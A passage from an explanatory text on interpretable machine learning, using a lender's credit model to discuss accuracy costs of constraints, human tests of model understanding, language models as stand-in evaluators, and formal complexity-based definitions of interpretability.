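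Suppose the best possible tree of any size would misclassify 10% of borrowers, and the best tree with eight leaves 12%. Trees trained on 500 cases might have error rates 6 and 2 points higher than these, so the small tree does better, at 14% against 16%. With 50,000 cases, the differences might shrink to 0.5 and 0.2 points, and the small tree does worse, at 12.2% against 10.5%. Studies that report opposite effects of a constraint can therefore both be right. A lender whose constraint did not reduce accuracy in a small pilot should measure its effect again once it has more data.

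### COMPAS, credit scores and manholes

On the Florida data, the three-rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. This is good evidence that a court doesn't need a secret score with more than 130 inputs. It is weaker evidence that interpretable models can match standard machine-learning methods, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin infers from its documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the list may only have matched another fairly simple model. She has better support from studies that found interpretable methods about as accurate as standard ones at predicting recidivism across many crime types.

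Rudin gives a similar example from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and an additive model she helped build won one of the prizes.

Her third case is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including events in manholes. The data included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. The most accurate models it found were sparse and used meaningful features.

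Rudin and colleagues conclude that experiments on fixed datasets miss much of the benefit of interpretability. The grid project supports this conclusion, but a team could use a readable model to find faults in its data and then train a black box on the corrected data. The project is therefore stronger evidence for building an interpretable model than for deploying one, although an accuracy difference of at most 1% gives little reason to switch to a black box at the end.

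### The Rashomon-set argument

Rudin also offers an explanation of why accurate interpretable models might exist in so many fields. It relies on the *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models in a class whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

1. A finite dataset can't settle which model is best, so many different models may predict almost equally well.
2. If there are enough of these models and their predictions vary enough, some of them can probably be approximated well by simpler functions.
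3. Some of those simpler functions are probably accurate enough to be in the set too.
4. An accurate interpretable model therefore often exists.

Suppose the best model misclassifies 12% of borrowers and the lender accepts any error rate up to 13%. The lender then needs only one model within that limit that a loan officer can read. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) places the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in cases where no such model exists, and calls the lost accuracy the "price" of interpretability. If the best readable model misclassifies 15% of borrowers, the lender loses 3 percentage points of accuracy by using it instead of the best model.

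The argument is plausible, but whether its second step holds depends on the problem. Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common because different algorithms often score about the same on the same data. A modeller can check for one by training several kinds of complex model. Similar scores are encouraging but don't guarantee that a simple model will match them. For example, many neural networks might identify birds about equally well, but nobody would expect a short list of rules about pixels to match them.

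Even when a simple model exists, a computer may not be able to find it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for several conditions that must all hold. No known algorithm finds an accurate rule of this form quickly in every case, even when one fits the data perfectly. A computer can learn the same relationship efficiently if it can output a much longer formula, possibly with thousands of parts.

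### What benchmarks show

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison of interpretable models in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They used 216 real datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome (regression) and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome (classification). They tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification, including linear models, trees, additive models and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits the data.

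On regression, the models ranked clearly, with EBMs first, symbolic regression second and plain linear models near the bottom. On classification, EBMs led slightly and Naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other models' results overlapped too much to rank. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict from a dataset's characteristics which classifier would do best on it, and mostly failed. They advise modellers to try several classifiers.

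The experiments included no black-box models, so the results can't be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost to interpretability in general, only how much is lost to some particular constraints. An additive model can represent any linear model, so when an EBM clearly beats a linear model, requiring straight lines has probably reduced accuracy by at least the difference between them. Requiring sparsity reduced accuracy less. Trees from GOSDT, the exact method, were much smaller than ordinary trees and only slightly less accurate, though they took about 100 times as long to train.

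Studies that include black boxes mostly find small average gaps in accuracy. Krishnamoorthy's compact models came within 1.4 AUC points (0.014) of tuned boosted trees on his 40 datasets, and EBMs did slightly better than his models. His models lost more where three or more features interacted. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, the additive model was 1.7 points behind the black boxes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an older comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, in which black boxes were more accurate by a limited margin. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat standard interpretable models on nearly all its test datasets. If that result holds up, interpretable models can be more accurate than the standard ones. Krishnamoorthy and the developers of XNNTab were testing their own methods,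 so independent tests might be less favourable.

Small gaps in accuracy can still matter. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose that always predicting the more common outcome is wrong 30% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time. A simple model that achieves 90% of that improvement is wrong 12% of the time, so it makes 20% more mistakes than the complex model.

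The black boxes have also improved. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that neural networks generally had no advantage on tables of meaningful features. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuously updated benchmark of 51 such datasets and found that the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees when given enough tuning. By October 2026, according to *TabAbax* (2026), the leaders were *tabular foundation models*, networks trained in advance on many other tables. Tuned versions of the boosted-tree methods LightGBM and XGBoost ranked 25th and 36th out of 99 entries.

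The benchmark also reports *improvability*, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines for each dataset as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. XGBoost averaged 17.8%, so where its error was 0.100, the best method's would typically be about 0.082. This overstates what a modeller could gain, because the best of 99 entries is picked for each dataset after the results are known. Still, an interpretable model that matches XGBoost may no longer match the best black box.

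### Measuring the cost on one problem

A lender can't work out from averages over other people's data how much a constraint will reduce accuracy on its own data. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing black boxes should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender can make this comparison itself by training an unconstrained reference model, adding constraints one at a time, comparing each loss of accuracy with the uncertainty of the test score, and checking which cases the model now gets wrong.

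Both the constrained model and the reference model need proper tuning, because a poorly tuned reference model makes it look as if constraints don't reduce accuracy. A comparison can also put the constrained model at a disadvantage. According to Billa and colleagues, an earlier study that found a rival additive method could beat EBMs had not let the EBMs use any interactions.

Suppose the lender holds back 4,000 borrowers as a test set and gets the results below. Each model keeps the constraints of the one above it, and the last three columns compare the two.

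| Model | Mistakes | New mistakes | Mistakes fixed | Change in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no constraints | 480 (12.0%) | | | |
| Monotone in three features | 476 (11.9%) | 30 | 34 | −0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Additive | 492 (12.3%) | 58 | 42 | +0.4 ± 0.5 |
| At most 8 features | 500 (12.5%) | 36 | 28 | +0.2 ± 0.4 |
| Small whole-number points | 564 (14.1%) | 160 | 96 | +1.6 ± 0.8 |

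The last column gives an approximate 95% range:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{2\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Here $b$ is the number of new mistakes, $c$ the number fixed and $n$ the size of the test set. Borrowers whom both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. For the additive model, the change is (58 − 42)/4,000, or 0.4 percentage points, and the uncertainty is 2 × √100/4,000, or 0.5 percentage points.

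Calculated separately, the ranges would be 12.5% ± 1.0 for the 8-feature model and 14.1% ± 1.1 for the points score. These ranges overlap, so an analyst who relied on them might dismiss a loss of accuracy that the paired comparison shows clearly.

The first three constraints each change accuracy by less than the uncertainty, but small losses can add up, so the lender should also compare the 8-feature model directly with the reference. The 8-feature model makes 20 more mistakes. If it adds 82 mistakes and corrects 62, accuracy falls by 0.5 ± 0.6 points. That result is consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of 1.1 points, or 44 extra mistakes per 4,000 borrowers. The lender should decide before the test how large a loss it would accept.

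A smaller dataset gives wider ranges, and the result may depend on which cases are in the test set. For datasets with fewer than 2,500 cases, Erickson and colleagues divide the data into three parts, test on each part in turn, and repeat this ten times with new divisions. Trying many constraints on one test set is also a problem, because the best score may be partly due to luck. The lender can avoid this by choosing among models on other held-back data and using the test set only for the final comparison.

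The total also doesn't show which borrowers the extra mistakes affect. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 borrowers have short credit histories. When the lender switches to whole-number points, mistakes in this group rise from 80 to 130, or from 20% to 32.5%. For everyone else they rise only from 420 to 434, or from 11.7% to 12.1%. Allowing one more feature for these 400 borrowers might recover most of the lost accuracy, and the score would still be short. The lender should also count missed defaults separately from good borrowers refused, since one kind of mistake may cost much more than the other.

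The analyst should check how the points were chosen before blaming the constraint for the lost accuracy. If the points came from rounding ordinary coefficients, an exact search might find a more accurate score of the same size. If a loan officer reading the 8-feature model notices that the database records missing payment histories as zero late payments, the lender should correct the records and retrain every model, including the reference model, because its 12.0% came from the same faulty data.

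## Testing whether people understand the model

The lender's points score makes 64 more mistakes per 4,000 borrowers than its 8-feature model. Those extra mistakes may be acceptable if loan officers understand the points score better. The lender has to test both models on loan officers to find out, because a model's accuracy and size don't show how well people understand it.

### Three kinds of evaluation

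Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real job. For example, a lender might compare loan officers' decisions on real applications with and without the printed score. This measures what the lender cares about, but it is slow and expensive, since loans take years to go bad. It also doesn't show why decisions improved, since officers might only have copied accurate predictions that they didn't understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the model's explanations with ones that people write for each other, which gives an idea of how much explanations could help.

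A *human-grounded* evaluation tests people, often laypeople, on a simpler task that keeps the essential parts of the real one. Researchers can then recruit hundreds of participants and change one thing at a time. But the results may not carry over to experts, who know more and have more at stake.

A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people, only a proxy such as the number of rules. It costs almost nothing, but it is informative only if somebody has shown that people better understand models that do well on the proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow it when a method isn't yet mature or experiments on people would be unethical. Researchers often don't validate the proxy. In their benchmark, Billa and colleagues treat a limit on tree depth as ensuring simulatability, although it guarantees only that the trees are shallow.

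Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to claim only what their evaluation supports. A researcher who has only counted the rules in a list can claim that it is shorter, but not that doctors understand it better.

### What to ask people

In *forward simulation*, a person gets the model and a case and works out the output. The tester has to hide the model's answer because participants could otherwise just read it off, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out. That study also used a task in which neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition would help. Without that precaution, a loan officer might correctly predict a refusal for someone with six late payments by relying on knowledge of lending, while knowing nothing about the model. Even a fair test of prediction covers only one of the abilities that make up understanding, since a person can get every answer right by following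 the steps mechanically.

In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees a case and its output and says what would have to change to produce a different output. In an easier version, the person is given the change and says whether it would alter the output. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but someone can answer every question correctly and still not notice that the model is wrong.

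Testers can show people cases in which the model makes a mistake and see whether they override it. Testers also need to include cases in which the model is right, because otherwise a person who distrusted every prediction would get a perfect score.

The easiest test to run is to show people two explanations and ask which is better. This measures appeal, as did the two neurologists' ratings of dementia rules, and people can like a model without being able to use it.

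### Four experiments on apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. They all saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these features or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden, which made four groups. The two-feature model was

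$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented rather than what it predicted.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

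People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. In an unplanned analysis, those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, even compared with people who saw none.

The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better to copy its predictions. But people with the visible two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one.

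Surprisingly, people who saw the model's coefficients corrected an implausibly high prediction less than people who didn't. The prediction was about $1.5 million for an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

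A second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones and gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured the *weight of advice*:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $800,000 gives the model a weight of 0.5. Again, people gave no more weight to the visible two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one. This time, though, those who saw the coefficients corrected the model's predictions for the odd apartments as well as everyone else.

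Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible explanations for the change. The coefficients might have distracted people from the strange layout unless they had already studied the apartment themselves. Or people in the earlier experiments might have stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's prediction, and that guess was higher if they could simulate the model well.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, removed the guessing step. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, so the guessing step can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even odder apartment, with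 the same number of bedrooms and bathrooms in 350 square feet, a difference in the same direction remained but was not statistically significant.

### Whether the cause was information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people with information. This explanation fits the effect of the message but fits the first experiment less well. Making the model visible added three numbers to the screen when it had two features and nine when it had eight. If overload were the whole cause, people who saw nine numbers should have done clearly worse on the odd apartment than those who saw three, but the number of features had no significant effect there.

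Alternatively, a visible coefficient may give people a reason to accept the prediction. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 may take this as a fact about New York. The red message told people what to reconsider, so it would help whether the problem was this belief or distraction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the message helps than that distraction caused the problem.

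It is also unclear how far the results apply to experts. The participants were laypeople who were paid a flat fee, and an estate agent might notice without being told that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom apartment. The models also had quirks. People with the two-feature model could see six features that it ignored, and may have thought it crude. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which looks like a mistake.

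The experiments show that people don't always make better decisions when they can see how a simple model works. Visible coefficients can still be useful. The researchers themselves used the coefficient for bathrooms to work out where the model would fail, and designed the odd apartment accordingly. A lender's analyst who sets out to find faults could do the same, but a loan officer working through a queue of applications might not.

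Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people in the officer's position about unusual cases, asking for their judgement before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's workings until they ask to see them. The researchers tested only the warnings directly.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested whether some parts of a model are harder for people to work with than others. They used *decision sets*, which are collections of if-then rules whose order doesn't matter, unlike in a rule list. The rules described what imaginary aliens liked to eat or which medicines they needed, so prior knowledge couldn't help. Participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked a proposed one, or said whether changing one feature would make a difference.

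The researchers varied three kinds of complexity:

- the size of the model, from 2 to 10 rules with 2 or 5 terms in each output
- the number of new concepts, from 1 to 5
- the number of times that the features of the case appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5

New concepts slowed people most. Each one added about 6 seconds to a correct answer, compared with about 1 second for each extra rule and 2 for each extra output term. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from 2 rules to 10 added about 9. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both food and medicine, but the effect of size was significant for only one. Repeating features had no significant effect. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of decision sets have often tried to reduce overlap between rules, a form of repetition, although length and new concepts seem to matter more.

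Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full instead of using a defined term, although this made the lines longer. For example, a rule would say "feverish and hoarse, or dizzy" instead of "unwell", a word the model had defined that way.

The paper calls these concepts "cognitive chunks", but they were new to participants, who had to look up the definitions. The result therefore suggests that a lender shouldn't invent a term such as "thin-file risk" to shorten its rules, but it isn't evidence against using groupings that doctors already know.

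None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, which probably turned any difficulty into longer response times. They also kept only 367 of their 900 recruits, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. For people who find logical rules hard, extra complexity might lead to wrong answers as well as slower ones.

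### Comparing trees, logistic regression and networks

We can't compare a tree with a neural network by counting rules. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) instead counted the operations a computer performs to process one case. In a tree, each condition takes three operations and the endpoint takes two more, so a path with 5 conditions takes 17.

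The researchers recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, with a worksheet that broke the last two into arithmetic steps. They then gave the output for a slightly changed input without a new worksheet. All the answers were yes or no, and the researchers balanced them so that guessing would be right half the time.

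| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did best with trees on both tasks. On the original input, they did slightly but not significantly better with logistic regression than with the network, probably because the worksheet turned both models into arithmetic that people could do without understanding it. On the changed input, they did significantly better with logistic regression, while their score for the network was indistinguishable from guessing. A team that tested only forward simulation could therefore conclude that the network was about as interpretable as the regression.

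People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some needed more than 30 minutes for the network. According to the abstract, accuracy also fell as operations increased, but this was clear only for trees. The other two models covered a narrow range of operation counts, so we can't tell from the data whether 50 operations are equally hard in a tree and in a regression. The operation count is a reasonable proxy for the time a person needs, but there is much less evidence that it predicts mistakes.

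A model's layout can also matter. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees and two kinds of rules with *decision tables*, which list combinations of conditions and the output for each. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and preferred them. A table and a tree can represent the same function, so a team may be able to make a model easier to use without changing its predictions. Tables are practical only with a few features, because they grow quickly as features are added.

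### Language models as stand-in readers

Experiments on people are slow, so some researchers have used language models instead. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the printed description of a fitted model and asked it questions about the fitted model's behaviour, such as what that model would predict for a certain input. They wrote 200 such tests and held back 157 to check that new models hadn't just been tailored to the other 43. On those 157, the language model answered 69% correctly for ordinary linear regression and 17% for TabPFN, a tabular foundation model.

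The ranking looks sensible, but Singh and colleagues wanted models that software agents could read, and they warn that agents and people have different needs. Tools for people often use charts, which agents may have trouble parsing. An additive model with clear curves could therefore score badly with a language model and well with a doctor, while a long equation might do the reverse.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) repeated five earlier studies of explanations, with 14 language models in place of the human participants, and compared how people and the language models ranked the types of explanation. In one of the original studies, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a classifier with the help of one of three dashboards. The rankings from 12 of the 14 language models correlated positively with the human one, but the 95% interval excluded zero for only 5.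 Even a random ranking of three dashboards has a 50% chance of correlating positively. Agreement was much higher in a study of film recommendations, where GPT-5's average ratings of six types of explanation correlated at 0.90 with people's.

Kenny and colleagues compare rankings because they don't expect the scores to match. Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another. A language model that scores 20 points higher on both ranks them correctly, at 84% and 79%. If it scores 12 points higher on the first and 20 on the second, it gets 76% and 79% and ranks them in the wrong order. Language models are therefore least reliable as stand-ins for people when the real difference between explanations is small, which is also when a team most needs a careful test.

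A language model may also answer without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes tests in which a language model had to predict a classifier's outputs. Its answers were often the same whether it received examples and explanations or only the task and the names of the classes. A high score in such a test is therefore no evidence that the explanations helped, although the language model may still have used them. *ConSim* (2025) reduces the problem by replacing the class names with meaningless labels, so that the language model's general knowledge is less useful.

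*ConSim* recommends using language models to run larger experiments before investing in human studies, not to replace those studies. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) sensibly gives people a subset of the same questions. All this work on agreement concerns explanations of other models, so it is little evidence of how well a language model could stand in for a loan officer reading a points score.

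### A test plan for the lender's points score

The participants should be loan officers who will use the score, including some new ones, not the analysts who built it. The lender could randomly assign them to three groups. One gets the printed points score, another gets the printed curves of the 8-feature model, and the third sees only the decisions. As in the apartment experiments, every group should see the same applicants, chosen so that both models make the same decision about each.

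Each officer in the first two groups could answer three sets of questions, with two minutes for each question:

- For 8 applicants, predict the model's decision, which the lender hides.
- For 16 applicants, say whether a given change, such as one fewer late payment, would reverse the decision.
- For 8 applicants, see the decision and either accept or override it. The model should be wrong about 4 of them, including some whose missing payment history the database records as zero late payments.

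The group that sees only decisions would answer only the last set of questions. In each of the first two sets, half the correct answers should be "refuse" or "yes", depending on the set. If 80% of the applicants were approved, an officer who always answered "approve" would score 80% without reading anything. Before involving any officers, the lender can give the questions to a language model without the printout. If the language model gets most of them right, the questions probably test general knowledge about lending.

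The main measure could be the share of the 16 what-if questions that each officer gets right. The number of officers needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the officers' scores, which the lender can estimate from a small pilot. If $\sigma$ is 15 points and the lender wants to detect a difference of 10, it needs 16 × 225 / 100 = 36 officers per group. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take 144. The calculation uses officers and not answers because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together, so 36 officers who answer 16 questions each don't provide 576 independent results.

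Overrides are harder to measure because each officer sees only four wrong decisions. If $\sigma$ is 30 points for overrides, 36 officers per group are enough to detect a difference of 20 points but not a much smaller one.

A lender with only 40 officers could have each one use both printed models, in random order, which removes differences between people from the comparison. But what officers learn from one model may affect how they use the other. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who could see the two-feature model's coefficients began to make estimates close to the model's predictions before seeing them, apparently because they had learned the coefficients.

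Before the test, the lender should write down which results would count against the points score. It might choose these:

- The 95% range for the officers' average on the what-if questions extends below 80%. With 36 officers, an average of 84% has a range of about 79% to 89%, so it would fail.
- The officers with the points score don't clearly beat those with the 8-feature model. Their lead would have to exceed about 7 points to rule out chance. Otherwise the lender has no evidence of a benefit to offset the 64 extra mistakes, and should use the more accurate model.
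- The officers with the points score override fewer wrong decisions than those who see no model. The lender should then try flagging unusual applications or asking for the officer's judgement first.

The last comparison has an uncertainty of about 14 points, so a result of no difference would still be consistent with moderate harm. The lender could reduce the uncertainty by recruiting more officers or including more wrong decisions. If it changes the printout after a failure, it should run the next test with new applicants and with officers who haven't seen the old version, because people who have practised on the score would make almost any new printout look better.

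## Whether interpretability can be defined formally or only by example

The lender's test can show that its loan officers understand its points score, but not what that score has in common with a rule list a judge can follow or a curve a doctor can read. A general definition of interpretability would have to identify what these share, and many researchers work without one.

### Definition by example

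Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a common practice as "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher declares that some family of models, such as sparse linear models or rule lists, is interpretable, and then looks for a better way to train them. Readers accept the claim because the examples look right to them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is more reasonable than it sounds, because people have to understand the models and also judge whether they are interpretable. The examples can also be used to test formal definitions. Most people would reject a definition that counted a network with a million weights as interpretable but not the three-rule Florida list.

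But examples don't settle the cases between them. Nearly everyone would call a tree with 5 conditions easy to follow and one with 200 hard, but that doesn't determine how to classify one with 40. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how anyone could compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, the stored examples that some models compare with new cases. Suppose one lender's model adds up points for 5 features. Another's compares each applicant with 5 past borrowers and predicts the outcome of the most similar one. Both models have five parts, but a loan officer using the first adds five numbers, while one using the second judges five resemblances, each based on a file of perhaps 40 facts. Counting parts doesn't show which model is easier to follow, and neither does comparing them with accepted examples, since both resemble models that people already accept.

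Rudin and colleagues don't think a general answer is necessary. They think listing every measure of interpretability would be as futile as listing every measure of predictive performance. They are right about lists, but many performance measures share a single form, the average loss over all cases, with a blank for how bad each mistake is. A lender that loses ten times as much on a missed default as on refusing a good borrower can fill the blank with 10 and 1. A definition of interpretability could also have a fixed form with a blank. The formal proposals differ in whether the blank is for a question about the model or for a person.

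### How much computation an explanation takes

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another if a given question about its models' predictions takes fundamentally less computation to answer. This definition does not refer to what a person can understand.

To illustrate the questions, suppose a lender gives 3 points for late payments, 2 for a short credit history, 2 for a low income, 1 for owning no property and 1 for a large loan, and refuses anyone with 5 or more. An applicant with late payments, a short history and a low income has 7 points.

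- *Minimum change required* is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision. Here it is one, because without the late payments she would have 4 points.
- A *minimum sufficient reason* is the smallest set of her current values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other values are. Here it has two members, since late payments and a short history already make 5 points.
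- *Counting completions* means fixing some features and counting how many combinations of the rest lead to a given decision. With late payments fixed, 13 of the 16 combinations of the other four features end in refusal.

Barceló and colleagues also study the easier task of checking whether a proposed set of values is a sufficient reason. They compare three classes of model, all with yes-no features and a yes-no output. A *free binary decision diagram* generalizes a decision tree by allowing branches to merge, and no path tests the same feature twice. A *perceptron* is a linear model with a cut-off, like the score above. A *multilayer perceptron* is an ordinary neural network with hidden layers.

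| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on every instance of the other problems. The coNP-complete problems are the complements of the NP-complete ones, so the hard part is showing that no counterexample exists. The #P-complete problems require counting solutions instead of finding one. Researchers expect a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem to stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

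Networks do worse than decision diagrams on every question and worse than perceptrons on all but counting, which agrees with common opinion. The ranking of trees and linear models reverses on the smallest sufficient reason. Linear models do better there because a computer can rank the applicant's values by how much each contributes, then add them in that order until they guarantee the decision. A tree has no such ranking, since a feature may matter on one branch and not on another.

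Counting is easier for decision trees than for linear models. A computer can start at the leaves of a tree and combine the counts from the two branches at each split. For a linear model, it has to count the combinations of features whose coefficients add up to more than the cut-off. With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for all coefficients.

That disadvantage disappears if the coefficients are small whole numbers. With 50 features worth up to 10 points each, there are at most 501 possible totals, and a computer can add one feature at a time, tallying how many combinations reach each total. This takes about 25,000 additions. Barceló and colleagues prove the general result. They also prove that a computer can efficiently approximate the count for any linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for networks. Points scores use small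 whole numbers so that people can add them up, and this restriction also makes them more interpretable by a formal standard that doesn't consider human abilities.

These categories don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. A finer analysis, which treats the number of changed features as small, ranks 6-layer networks above 36-layer ones on the minimum change required. It relies on an unproved assumption and limited weight precision, and it doesn't show whether 6 layers are better than 12. Later papers apply complexity theory to other kinds of model. Examples are *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), which studies combinations of several models.

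With this approach, anyone can check the proofs, and nobody can stretch the definition to suit a product. But it concerns how fast the worst-case work grows across a whole class of models, so we learn little from it about a particular model. If the lender's small network had 5 yes-no features, a computer could answer every question from a table of the 32 possible inputs. Nobody could read a tree with a million leaves, even though trees as a class do well on three of the four questions.

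A task can also be easy for a computer but impossible for a person. The work on monotone classifiers showed that a computer can find an exact reason for a prediction by running the model twice per feature. A monotone network with a million weights would therefore rate well on how easily a computer can check sufficient reasons, even though nobody could follow the network.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of questions, and they don't claim to have found the right definition. They describe their work as a study of how well a formal notion matches folk wisdom about interpretability. Examples therefore still serve as the test of the definition, since most readers would have faulted it if the proofs had ranked deep networks as more interpretable than decision trees.

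### Tree paths with redundant conditions

Examples can mislead too. Decision trees are a standard example of an interpretable model, and people often treat the path a case takes through a tree as the reason for its prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that this path often includes conditions that aren't needed to explain the prediction.

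Suppose a lender uses this tree:

1. Is the applicant in default on another loan? If so, refuse.
2. If not, has she been bankrupt in the past six years? If so, refuse.
3. If not, has she made more than three late payments? If so, refuse. Otherwise, approve.

An applicant with five late payments, no default and no bankruptcy takes the path "not in default, not bankrupt, more than three late payments" and is refused. A condition is redundant if dropping it doesn't make approval possible. If we drop "not in default", she might be in default, but the lender would refuse her anyway. The same is true of "not bankrupt". If we drop the condition about late payments, she could be approved. The late payments are therefore a complete reason for the refusal. A letter that quoted the whole path would imply that the lender refused her partly because she was *not* in default.

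A better tree wouldn't solve this. Any tree for this policy has to check all three features before it approves anyone, so at least one refusal comes only at the third check. With 20 such grounds for refusal, even the smallest tree would have a refusal path with 20 conditions, only one of which mattered.

Izza and colleagues prove that the excess can be arbitrarily large, even in a tree of minimum size, and that only a very restricted class of functions avoids it. They also found redundant conditions in trees from several learning algorithms, in textbook examples and in provably optimal sparse trees. The problem affects answers to "why was I refused?" more than answers to "what would have to change?", because the latter always match the conditions on one of the tree's paths.

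*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) shows how to test for redundant conditions in time proportional to the size of the input, and how to quickly find a reason that has none. Such a reason isn't always the shortest one, so this result is consistent with the table above, where finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even for trees.

Suppose a lender refuses people who are in default and people who have both a low income and a short credit history. An applicant meets all three conditions. If the computer first drops "in default", the other two conditions still guarantee refusal, but it can't drop either of them without losing that guarantee. It stops with a reason of two conditions, although "in default" alone would have been enough. It is easy to find a reason from which no condition can be dropped, but hard to make sure that no other reason is shorter.

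Some models happen not to have this problem. In the Florida rule list, all three rules predict an arrest, so any rule that fits a person is a sufficient reason for the prediction. Someone with five prior offences can point to the third rule and ignore the first two. If some of the rules predicted no arrest, the earlier rules could change the prediction.

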